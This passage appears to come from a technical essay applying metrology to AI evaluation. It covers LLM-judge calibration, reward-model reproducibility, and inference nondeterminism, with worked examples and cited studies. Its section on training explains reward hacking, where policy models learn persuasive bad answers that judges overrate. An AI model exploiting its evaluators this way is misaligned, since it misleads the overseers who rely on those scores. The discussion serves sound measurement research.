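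In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a judge does save labels. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and policy model, and used the answer keys as the truth. The corrected judge needed fewer labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These counts favour the judges, because they rest on the assumptions that running a judge is free and that evaluators can find right and wrong answers for the calibration set without extra labelling.

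High agreement with the answer key did not guarantee that a judge would reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of these questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. The correction depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

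Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges gave a lower variance than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. Calibrating a judge for a single policy model is therefore often a poor use of human labels, but calibration could still be worthwhile if the evaluator can reuse it for many policy models.

### When a calibration carries over to another policy model

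The correction can remain valid when the share of acceptable responses changes. Sensitivity and specificity are rates within the acceptable and the unacceptable responses, so they need not change when a better policy model produces more acceptable ones. Other measures of the judge, such as the share of its passes that are right, do change. In the calibration set, with 100 responses of each kind, the judge passed 90 acceptable and 30 unacceptable responses, so 75% of its passes were right. Among the 1,000 test responses, about 94% of its passes are right because a larger share of the responses is acceptable, so carrying over the 75% would give a badly wrong answer. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased under such changes, while several alternatives do not.

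That result assumes that the judge treats an unacceptable response from one model like an unacceptable response from any other. Suppose a new policy model writes bad answers that are more persuasive, so that the judge fails only 50% of them. Its sensitivity stays at 0.90. If 75% of the new model's responses are acceptable, the judge passes

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

The old calibration again converts 0.80 to 0.83, so the evaluator concludes that the two models are equally good, although the new one is 8 percentage points worse. The stated uncertainty of 0.05 does not account for this error, and a larger calibration set from the old model would reduce the stated uncertainty without correcting the error.

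In metrological terms, this is a failure of commutability. The old model's labelled responses were the reference material, and the new model's responses were the routine samples. The judge responds differently to the two even when their true values are the same. The calibration failed even though the labels and the algebra were correct, just as a serum with a correctly certified value can miscalibrate a blood test if its preservative interferes with the test.

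Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If the sensitivity on the new model's responses differs from the calibrated value by Δq1 and the specificity by Δq0, the corrected share is wrong by

[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J,

where J comes from the old calibration. In the example this is (0.25 × 0.20)/0.60, or about 0.083. Dividing by J makes weak judges especially risky. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, comparing the two models with a shared calibration was less accurate than using the raw pass rates.

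### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler then tested shared calibration on real responses from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge saw each question and the model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning was sound enough to reach the right answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the correct answers. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The results below are for biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences don't match exactly.

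| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 |

Gemma 3 was slightly better than Qwen, but the shared calibration put it 33 percentage points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). A different judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 21.8 points. The error came mostly from a difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity to the two models' correct answers. It passed 99% of Qwen's and only 75% of Gemma 3's.

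Mistral Large had already put the models in the wrong order before the correction was applied. When two models share a calibration, the specificity cancels out and the corrected difference is the difference in pass rates divided by J. For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, this enlarges the difference and keeps its sign. Here it made the difference 2.6 times as large, still in the wrong direction. Separate calibrations removed the confident error but left an interval from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to show which model was better.

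Sharing the calibration was not the only problem. Even with Qwen's own error rates, Qwen's estimated accuracy was 0.577, and the true figure of 0.718 was just outside the 95% interval. Part of the gap in sensitivity may also come from a mismatch between two measurands, because the judge assessed reasoning while the answer key records only the final letter. If a model reached the right letter through bad reasoning and the judge failed it, that counted as an error by the judge.

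Fiedler proposes comparing J between models before sharing a calibration. This would have given a clear warning for biology but not for maths questions, where the estimated values of J for the two models were compatible with being equal. Mistral Large's shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points (95% interval 3 to 16) on maths when the models were practically tied. Similar values of J are weak evidence that a calibration can be shared, because changes in sensitivity and specificity can offset each other. If the sensitivity in the earlier example rose by 0.1 and the specificity fell by 0.1, J would still be 0.6, but the corrected share would be 17 percentage points too high. Comparing the two rates separately is safer.

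Another option is to test the calibration on each new policy model. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve on one model's responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, then checked whether it predicted the average label for four other models. It did for a near copy of the first model, a premium model and a model with a different prompt, but it failed for a model they had deliberately made unhelpful, whose average label was 0.31 below the prediction. After such a failure, they recommend recalibrating or not reporting an absolute score.

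A deliberately unhelpful model is an easy case. The persuasive model in the example has an error of only 0.08, and 50 human labels of its responses would give its true share with a standard uncertainty of about 0.06, so a check of that size would often miss the error. Passing the check is evidence of commutability only to the extent that it used enough labels to detect an error that matters.

### Why training makes failure likely

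A judge's calibration can fail when a developer also uses the judge to choose responses. Of the original model's 1,000 responses, about 833 are acceptable and 167 are not. The judge passes 750 of the acceptable ones and 50 of the others. Suppose the developer discards every response that the judge fails. Of the 800 that remain, 94% are acceptable, up from 83%. But the judge now passes all of them, so the old correction turns a pass rate of 1.00 into an impossible 1.17. The judge has already passed every unacceptable response that remains, so its specificity on the filtered set is zero.

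Training a policy model to satisfy a judge or reward model has a similar effect and can go further. With the filter, the evaluator could still rely on the finding that 94% of passed responses are acceptable. A policy model in training can learn to write new kinds of response, including ones that were absent from the calibration set and that the instrument overrates. Ordinary training is therefore likely to produce a model like the persuasive one in the earlier example, even if nobody intends it.

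Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the classic measurements of reward model over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, so they could look up the "true" score of any response. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policy models against the smaller ones. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

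When they optimised by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, the gain in the true score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A calibration from the start of training would have given no sign of the fall, because the relation between reward and true score was itself changing.

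Balashankar and colleagues reported that converting rewards to ranks before training reduces reward hacking. This is plausible because a rank can't exceed 1, whereas a raw reward can rise without limit. If a response already beats 99% of the base model's responses, raising its reward further adds at most 0.01 to its rank. But the conversion doesn't correct errors in how the reward model orders responses, so a persuasive false answer that it scores highest still gets a rank of 1.

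Uncertainty estimates might also help. Several research groups have reduced a response's reward when the models in an ensemble disagree about it. *RewardUQ* did not test its four methods inside a training loop, so its rankings do not show which would work best during training. For measurement, the safest practice is to recalibrate on the trained model's responses and to score the model with a reward model or judge that was not used to train it.

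### Errors in the human labels

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct, although raters often disagree and some are careless. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge it as a limitation.

Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of acceptable responses and 5% of unacceptable ones at random, and the calibration set is a large random sample of the original model's responses. About 83% of these responses are acceptable, so the errors make about a fifth of the responses labelled "unacceptable" acceptable ones. The judge rightly passes most of them, but each pass is counted as a mistake. This lowers the judge's measured specificity from 0.70 to 0.58, while its measured sensitivity hardly changes (0.89 instead of 0.90).

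For the original model, the corrected share becomes 0.80 instead of 0.83. The annotators would have labelled this same share acceptable, so the correction reproduces their errors. The error is much larger if the evaluator reuses the calibration for a weaker model. If half of that model's responses are acceptable, the judge passes 60% of all the model's responses, and the correction gives 0.37 instead of 0.50. Sensitivity and specificity have the advantage of staying the same when the share of acceptable responses changes, but only if the labels are right.

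Errors that people share with the judge are harder to find. If a confident tone inflates both the raters' scores and the judge's, their agreement makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Most raters in the ibuprofen example preferred the false answer, and a judge that passed it would have matched their labels. If the measurand is medical accuracy, calibrating against those raters would not reveal the mistake, however many labels they provided.

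### What evalstats does and assumes

Evaluators can make these corrections with evalstats, a free Python package that Arawjo (2026) presents in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. It takes a spreadsheet of judge scores with human labels for some of the rows, and returns corrected averages, intervals and significance tests.

The package uses prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form estimates the true average as

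judge's average on all responses + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled responses.

The judge's scores for the persuasive model average 0.80. In a random sample of the model's responses, human labels would average about 0.75 and the judge's scores about 0.80. The correction is then −0.05, which gives the correct estimate of 0.75. The method works here because humans label the new model's own responses, so there is no separate reference material that could fail to be commutable.

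evalstats also adjusts how much weight the judge gets, according to how well its scores track the labels. In the original example, labelling 200 random responses out of the 1,000 and using the judge in this way would give a standard uncertainty of about 0.023, compared with 0.026 from the labels alone and 0.048 from the sensitivity–specificity correction. Arawjo gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between judge and human scores. At 0.4, the judge makes the human labels worth about one and a half times their number. Below 0.2, it isn't worth using.

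Every policy model needs its own labels, which brings back much of the expense that led developers to use judges. Fiedler found that the method did better on the biology questions than the sensitivity–specificity correction. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 0.149 instead of 0.048, and its interval excluded the true value.

Arawjo shows why a judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In simulations that used a biased judge to compare equally good conditions, significance tests on raw rating-scale scores gave the most false positives when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random noise.

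A demonstration with synthetic data shows the opposite error. A developer compares a feedback tool's normal style with a plainer, shorter one on 60 transcripts, using a judge that rewards length. The shorter style is really 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge's scores show a difference of −0.08, even though its agreement with human labels is 0.83. With only 15 human labels for each style, evalstats estimates an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

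The correction requires people to label a random sample of responses from every condition, because a sample of the most interesting or doubtful ones would misrepresent the judge's usual errors. The evaluator must also develop the judge on separate data, because even rewording its prompt after looking at the labelled responses can make its errors seem smaller than they are. The package does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and it cannot detect wrong labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition.

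Perfect agreement in a small sample can also be misleading. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the package treats it as perfect, but a judge that is wrong on 5% of responses would match all 30 about 21% of the time. Until the package guards against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled set, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low, and disclosing them in the results.

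## How far results agree when a measurement is repeated

The uncertainty from a calibration covers the choice of labelled responses and test responses, but not the effects of a second evaluator retraining the reward model, wording the prompt differently or running the same test on another computer. Measuring those effects requires making the changes and repeating the measurement.

### Precision under stated conditions

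The JCGM vocabulary defines both repeatability and reproducibility as precision, meaning how closely repeated results agree. For repeatability, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the repeats are close together in time. For reproducibility, some of these conditions differ. Under the vocabulary, a report should state which ones changed and which did not, and calling a score "reproducible" without this information conveys very little.

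Computer scientists use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in several conflicting ways, often to describe whether someone can rerun published code. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, argues that researchers in language technology should adopt the metrologists' definitions unchanged. Under these definitions, both terms apply to measurements, not to systems or conclusions, and both have a numerical value.

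Belz uses seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum to show why the conditions of measurement matter. The results range from 87.2 to 92 grams, with a relative spread of 2.6%. The spread falls to 0.5% for four weighings from 2021 that differ only in the scales used, and to about 0.1% or less on either set of scales alone. Much of the 2.6% is probably because the ring became lighter in 1991, when conservators removed dirt and corrosion. An evaluator who tests a chatbot before and after an unannounced update has the same problem, because the chatbot itself has changed between the tests.

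Belz recommends first measuring repeatability, which is how much results vary when nothing is deliberately changed. Belz then takes the effect of changing a condition to be the spread with the change minus the spread without it. Subtracting the squares of the spreads and taking the square root would be better, because the variances of independent errors add. If results vary by 3% under the same conditions and by 5% in different laboratories, the laboratories contribute √(5² − 3²), or 4%, rather than the 2% given by simple subtraction.

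### A coefficient of variation

Belz measures precision with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For small samples, the formula is

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m,

where n is the number of results, m is their mean and s* is the standard deviation with a correction for small samples.

The main example is a program that grades essays by people learning German, Italian or Czech. Its developers reported a score of 0.726 on weighted F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1. Four other teams then obtained 0.680, 0.680, 0.722, 0.728, 0.680, 0.732 and 0.681. The eight scores have a mean of 0.7036 and a corrected standard deviation of 0.0261, which is 3.70% of the mean. Multiplying this percentage by 1 + 1/32 gives a CV* of 3.8%, which Belz considers high for a score that a program calculates.

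The eight scores form two groups, one at about 0.68 and the other between 0.72 and 0.73, with none near the mean. One researcher got 0.680 and 0.722 with the same code and random seed by running the program first on a Mac and then in a container, which fixes the versions of the surrounding software. The coefficient doesn't show this pattern, so the individual results are worth publishing as well.

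A coefficient of variation also needs a meaningful zero. When two groups of people rated the clarity of computer-written football reports from 1 to 7, their average ratings had a CV* of 11.0%. Renumbering the same ratings from 0 to 6 raised it to 13.2%. Belz therefore advises starting every rating scale at zero.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, isn't useful for mean rewards because their zero is arbitrary. Suppose several retrained reward models give one policy model an average reward of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The coefficient is about 10%, but adding 8 to every reward cuts it to 2%. Win rates have a meaningful zero, but the coefficient depends on whose win rate is used. A standard deviation of 3 percentage points is 30% of a win rate of 10%, but only 3.3% of the opponent's win rate of 90%, even though both figures describe the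 same comparisons. Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting the standard deviation itself, in percentage points for win rates and in log-odds for differences between rewards.

### How often published scores come out the same

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) covers 549 attempts to reproduce a published score under the same conditions. Thirty-six produced no score, for example because the code failed. Of the other 513, only 77 (15%) matched the original exactly. (The paper gives 14%, the share of all 549 attempts.) About three fifths of the differences were larger than 1% of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5%.

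The new score was worse in 258 cases and better in 178. Random variation alone should produce roughly equal numbers. The cause is unclear, but researchers may tend to publish their better runs, which would make a repeat run more likely to score worse. If developers of policy models do the same, their published alignment scores will be a little too high even when every score is correct.

Although the review covers research on language systems in general, not reward models, it supports reporting the size of a deviation as a number instead of judging whether the reproduction succeeded. The four teams that repeated the essay-grading study found similarly large deviations, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

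### Training the reward model again

A random seed sets the starting values of a neural network's parameters and the order or selection of its training data, so two runs of the same training procedure with different seeds produce different models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues separated the variation due to pretraining from the variation due to fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

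The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on the usual test, which uses pairs of summaries. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters each, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But the models often disagreed about which of several new summaries from a policy model was best.

| Number of summaries to choose from | Same choice, models from one pretraining run | Same choice, models from different pretraining runs | Same choice by chance |
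|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Results were similar for responses to requests for help, and the disagreement did not shrink consistently as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. These models are old and small by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The more lasting finding is that the standard deviation of accuracy is a poor indicator of how far retrained reward models agree on an individual response.

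Retraining also changes the apparent size of an improvement. A 3-billion-parameter reward model, used to pick the best of 64 summaries, scored its picks 2.21 higher on average than unselected summaries. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the same picks 1.68 higher, about a quarter less. These rewards can be compared because a penalty during training kept them all near zero. Picking the highest-scoring summary favours summaries that the model overrates, and another model is less likely to overrate the same ones. A developer who uses the same reward model to select responses and measure the gain will therefore exaggerate it.

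Eisenstein and colleagues also found an error shared by several of their reward models. When they trained policy models to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the average of all five. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked whether such disagreement arises only from different zero points. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze most of it and trained ten versions of the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a reward. On preferred responses from RewardBench, the variance of the ten rewards averaged more than 4 in each of the four subsets, or a standard deviation of about 2.

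To rule out constant offsets, the researchers also compared the gap between the scores that each of the ten versions gave the preferred and rejected responses. This gap varied substantially between versions too.

It is unclear whether this experiment exaggerates the effect of retraining. All ten versions shared the same frozen network, which removes the pretraining differences that had such a large effect in the earlier study. But nine of the final layers were new and trained for only half a pass through the data. If they started from random values, as is usual, some of the disagreement may be left over from those values.

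### A different template

To score material with a reward model, an evaluator must arrange it as a prompt and a response. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that the choice of arrangement can determine the result. They gave five open reward models pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. Their main template used a prompt asking whether "the following situation" was pleasant for the person, with the scenario as the response. With this template, the five models gave the more pleasant scenario the higher reward between 42% and 59% of the time.

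The researchers then replaced the prompt with a request to describe a pleasant situation, and accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. On a test of everyday morality, a similar change raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model INF-ORM-70B from 39% to almost 100%.

A likely reason is that reward models learn to score how well a response answers its prompt, and a scenario is a strange answer to a yes-or-no question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez so attribute the near-chance results to the format rather than to the models' ethical judgement. One template is a better version of the test than the other, but a reader who saw only the 42% figure could easily have concluded that the reward model had bad values. The specification of the measurement should therefore include the template.

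Adding one line of instructions can also reverse the direction of a bias. In another test, models chose between a sentence that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The reward model InternLM2-7B preferred the contradicting sentence in about 59% of pairs, but in about 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for one more sentence. The overall score of a second model, ArmoRM-8B, also changed sign, although both scores were close to zero. Results for particular kinds of stereotype were steadier, and those for gender, profession and race kept their sign wherever they differed from zero.

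Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again with a different batch size, the number of inputs the computer processes together. Batch size can alter the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Changing the batch size alone flipped the preference in 0.2% to 4.3% of pairs in the stereotype test. It flipped 2% to 20% in a test where only a pronoun differed, because the two rewards were often nearly equal.

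Changing the template flipped 13% to 23% of the choices between stereotype and anti-stereotype, well above numerical noise. In the pronoun test, it flipped 9% to 32% of the choices, a range that overlaps with the noise. Without repeated scoring, someone might have attributed all of the pronoun changes to the new template.

### Typing errors, web links and synonyms

A reward model should give much the same preferences if a user makes a typing error or pastes a meaningless web link after a question. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models and judges with ten kinds of change. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding quotation marks, random usernames or typing errors. The other five changed the responses, for example by using synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language.

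For each preference pair, they calculated the probability the model gave the preferred response before and after the change. The effect size is the average fall in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual changes in probability many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the observed one.

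In the paper's table of results for chat prompts, 22 of the 26 models became significantly less confident after at least one kind of change. Fifteen did so after a change to the prompt and also after a change to the responses, although the text gives 21. A random web link significantly affected 13 models, synonyms 20 and translation 22. Quotation marks and similar emphasis affected only two. Results for maths and code were much more stable than those for chat and safety.

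The web links are clearer evidence than the synonyms, because they don't affect which response is better. A clumsy synonym can make a good response worse, and a reward model that then scores it lower is working properly. The effect sizes are also hard to convert into an error in a score. A value of 0.5 could mean that the probability fell by 10 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 20, or by 1 point with a standard deviation of 2.

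Zang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so they tested only for falls in confidence, but a rise matters as much for reproducibility. When the responses appeared in a more detailed and structured format, one model's confidence in the preferred response rose, with an effect size of 0.49. The model passed the test even though irrelevant formatting had changed its confidence more than a web link changed that of most other models.

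Some evidence suggests that these weaknesses affect training. The researchers used each of ten of the reward models to train two policy models, one on clean data and one on altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the results. The more sensitive the reward model was, the worse the policy model trained on altered data tended to do against its clean counterpart (rank correlation −0.88). Ten reward models are a small sample, and the comparison depends on GPT-5's judgment.

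### Training and testing the policy model again

A developer who claims that a new training method raises alignment scores needs to know how much the scores vary between runs of the same method. Banerjee and colleagues ran the same training 80 times on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average of their ten rewards, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The scores had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.28. In 29% of the runs, the trained model scored below the model it had started from.

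They also developed a method that limits how far training can move the policy model towards responses with uncertain rewards. It reduced the standard deviation to 0.11, with a mean of 0.34. If another developer ran each method once, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.28² + 0.11²), or about 0.30, ten times the difference between the means. If the scores are normally distributed, the method with the lower mean would score higher about 46% of the time.

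In six further set-ups, the reward came from a judge that rated how pleasing a text was. Across all seven, between 18% and 48% of the ordinary training runs ended below the starting model. These figures probably overstate the usual variation with a judge, because the researchers added noise on purpose. The judge gave a range instead of a single grade, and the training program drew the reward at random from that range.

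Other evidence on run-to-run variation comes from tasks where a program checks the answer and no reward model is involved. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave nine models the same maths problems 20 times with different random seeds, without retraining them. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The higher figures are more likely to be ranges than standard deviations, because their smallest test has 30 problems, and a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

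On that test, a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The improvements reported for several recent training methods were within the chance variation in the original model's scores. Running one model on five computer clusters with different hardware also changed its score by up to 8%.

Repeating a test on the same trained model does not show how much the score would vary if the model were trained again. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026), Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues compared training sets for models that write software, using automatic tests to check the models' work. Models trained on two of these sets solved 32.3% and 24.0% of 100 tasks, with standard errors of about 1.8 percentage points from three attempts at each task. The gap is large compared with these errors, but they don't include the variation from fine-tuning each model again.

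### Different laboratories

Metrologists test reproducibility between laboratories by sending the same item, or samples from one batch, to all of them. Each laboratory measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty, and the organiser compares the reports with a reference value. A common measure of agreement is

E = (x − X) / √(U(x)² + U(X)²),

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and each U is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty. Suppose an institute reports that a chatbot refuses 92% ± 3% of dangerous requests and the reference value is 85% ± 4%. Then E is 7/5, or 1.4. A value above 1 suggests that the institute has made an error or understated its uncertainty.

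Government institutes have tested AI models together three times, through a network originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and whether the model invented details missing from a text it had to use. They most resemble a metrological comparison in keeping the model fixed.

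The next exercise, in February 2025, involved participants from nine members. The network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that they tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy and other risks. A judge and human graders assessed the responses. The judge's reliability compared with human review varied, and the participants recommended testing judges' instructions more rigorously. They also called for clearer guidelines for the human graders, which suggests the human grades were not yet a dependable reference.

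This exercise kept the models and risk categories the same, but the language, the translation and the human graders changed together. If a model seems safer in Korean than in Telugu, the difference could come from any of these three changes. Two institutes would have to grade the same Korean responses independently to separate the effect of the graders from that of the language.

The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The Singaporean institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led tests on cybersecurity. The participants explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that they were mainly studying problems of method, not the models' results. This is a sensible first step, since laboratories need a common procedure before their disagreement becomes informative, but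 it is not the same as estimating a standard deviation between laboratories.

REPROLANG, a 2020 project that Belz and colleagues describe, resembles a metrological comparison more closely in that independent teams tried to reproduce the published results of 11 papers on language technology. The teams submitted their software in containers, which the organisers ran and checked. The four new studies of the essay-grading program came from REPROLANG. The project had no reference values, so it could show how far the teams' results disagreed but not which were right.

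Institutes comparing reward models could begin by scoring the same fixed responses with the same model weights. Any difference in their scores would have to come from their software, hardware or template. Each institute could then generate its own responses from a shared policy model and score those, and later train its own reward model on the same preference pairs. Each step would add one source of variation to those already measured.

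### The size of the effects

The studies use different measures, so the table does not rank the conditions by importance.

| Condition changed | Study | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Ghazaryan and Dönmez | 0.2–4.3% of choices flipped in the stereotype test, 2–20% in the pronoun test |
| Prompt template | Ghazaryan and Dönmez | Accuracy of five reward models from 42–59% to 69–79% on one test; some overall bias scores changed sign |
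| Random web link in the prompt | Zang and colleagues | 13 of 26 reward models and judges significantly less confident |
| Synonyms in the responses | Zang and colleagues | 20 of 26 significantly less confident |
| Fine-tuning seed of the reward model | Eisenstein and colleagues | Same choice from 16 summaries 57% of the time |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of the reward model | Eisenstein and colleagues | Same choice from 16 summaries 40% of the time |
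| Final layer of the reward model | Banerjee and colleagues | Standard deviation of about 2 in the reward of one response |
| Training run of the policy model, rewarded by a reward model | Banerjee and colleagues | Standard deviation of 0.28 around a mean of 0.31 |
| Seed when testing a finished model, answers checked by a program | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Variation of up to 15 percentage points |
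| Hardware, answers checked by a program | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Up to 8% |
| Team, software and some test data, essay-grading program | Belz | Coefficient of variation of 3.8% |
| Institute | Joint testing exercises | Not designed to isolate this effect |

None of these studies changed the annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues trained every reward model for a task on the same labels, so their results leave out the variation from having new people label the responses under the same guidelines. That variation could be large, because changing the raters moved some values in the WS353 word-similarity benchmark by several points on a ten-point scale.

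None of these studies had a second laboratory train a reward model from the first laboratory's written recipe, which would be equivalent to building a Rockwell hardness machine from the written definition. Until somebody tries this, nobody will know whether a published recipe could serve as a reference or whether evaluators would have to share the same weights file.

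## Whether the instrument stays the same over time

The spring in a shop scale slowly weakens, so last year's calibration may no longer be accurate. Metrologists call this drift, a change in an instrument's readings caused by the instrument rather than by the object being measured or the surroundings. They recalibrate regularly to limit it. If records show that a balance drifts by up to 0.4 g a month, and its users can tolerate an error of 3 g, recalibrating every six months limits the drift to 2.4 g.

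Model weights don't wear out, but a model's scores can still change, often suddenly. If a provider replaces a judge model the day after an evaluator calibrates it, a yearly calibration schedule would leave the scores wrong for almost a year.

### Replaced and withdrawn models

Evaluators often run judges on a provider's servers and identify them by name. Some names are aliases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the name "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated version of that model, so the same request could reach a different model after an update. Newer names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", each refer to one fixed version. Even with a fixed version, Anthropic may change the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, which it warns occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. An evaluator can detect a switched alias by logging the version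 name returned with each response, but may not be able to detect a software change this way.

Providers also withdraw models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months after announcing it, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge that Lee and colleagues calibrated on Chatbot Arena votes, will be shut down the same day. After that, only customers who arrange dedicated capacity might be able to repeat such measurements. Evaluators can preserve some continuity by scoring the same responses with the old judge and its successor before the shutdown, but this adds another link to the traceability chain, with its own uncertainty.

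### How identical requests get different results

Scores can vary even when the weights don't change. Evaluators usually run judges at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word). Identical requests should then produce identical text, but on most servers they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is:

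1. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using it.
2. Running the model involves adding up long lists of numbers. To use the chip efficiently, the software divides these lists differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition.
3. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.
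4. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may diverge.

The lab asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

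Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two token scores are when batching changes a model's preferred token. They ran a small Qwen model on 32,640 next-token choices, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Only 4.3% of all choices were that close. A second run with one text at a time gave the same results as the first.

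The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. In a comparison on one type of chip, bfloat16, which is common in practice, gave 320 changes. The more precise float16 gave 45, and float32, which is much more precise still, gave none. Text length also mattered. With texts of 512 tokens, the results were identical at every batch size tested, so an evaluator who tested only that length would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable. With texts of 384 tokens, however, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the choices.

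A reward model doesn't generate text, so rounding can't change one token and thereby alter the ones that follow. Rounding should mostly affect the last digits of the reward. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) offers indirect support. It studies probes, small classifiers that calculate a number from a network's internal state, and finds that batch size hardly changes that state while the network is processing a prompt. The order of two nearly equal rewards can still flip, as it did when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the batch size.

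### Batch-invariant computation

Batch-invariant software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, it might always divide a list of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the pieces according to how many processors are free. With this software, all 1,000 of the lab's texts about Feynman were identical.

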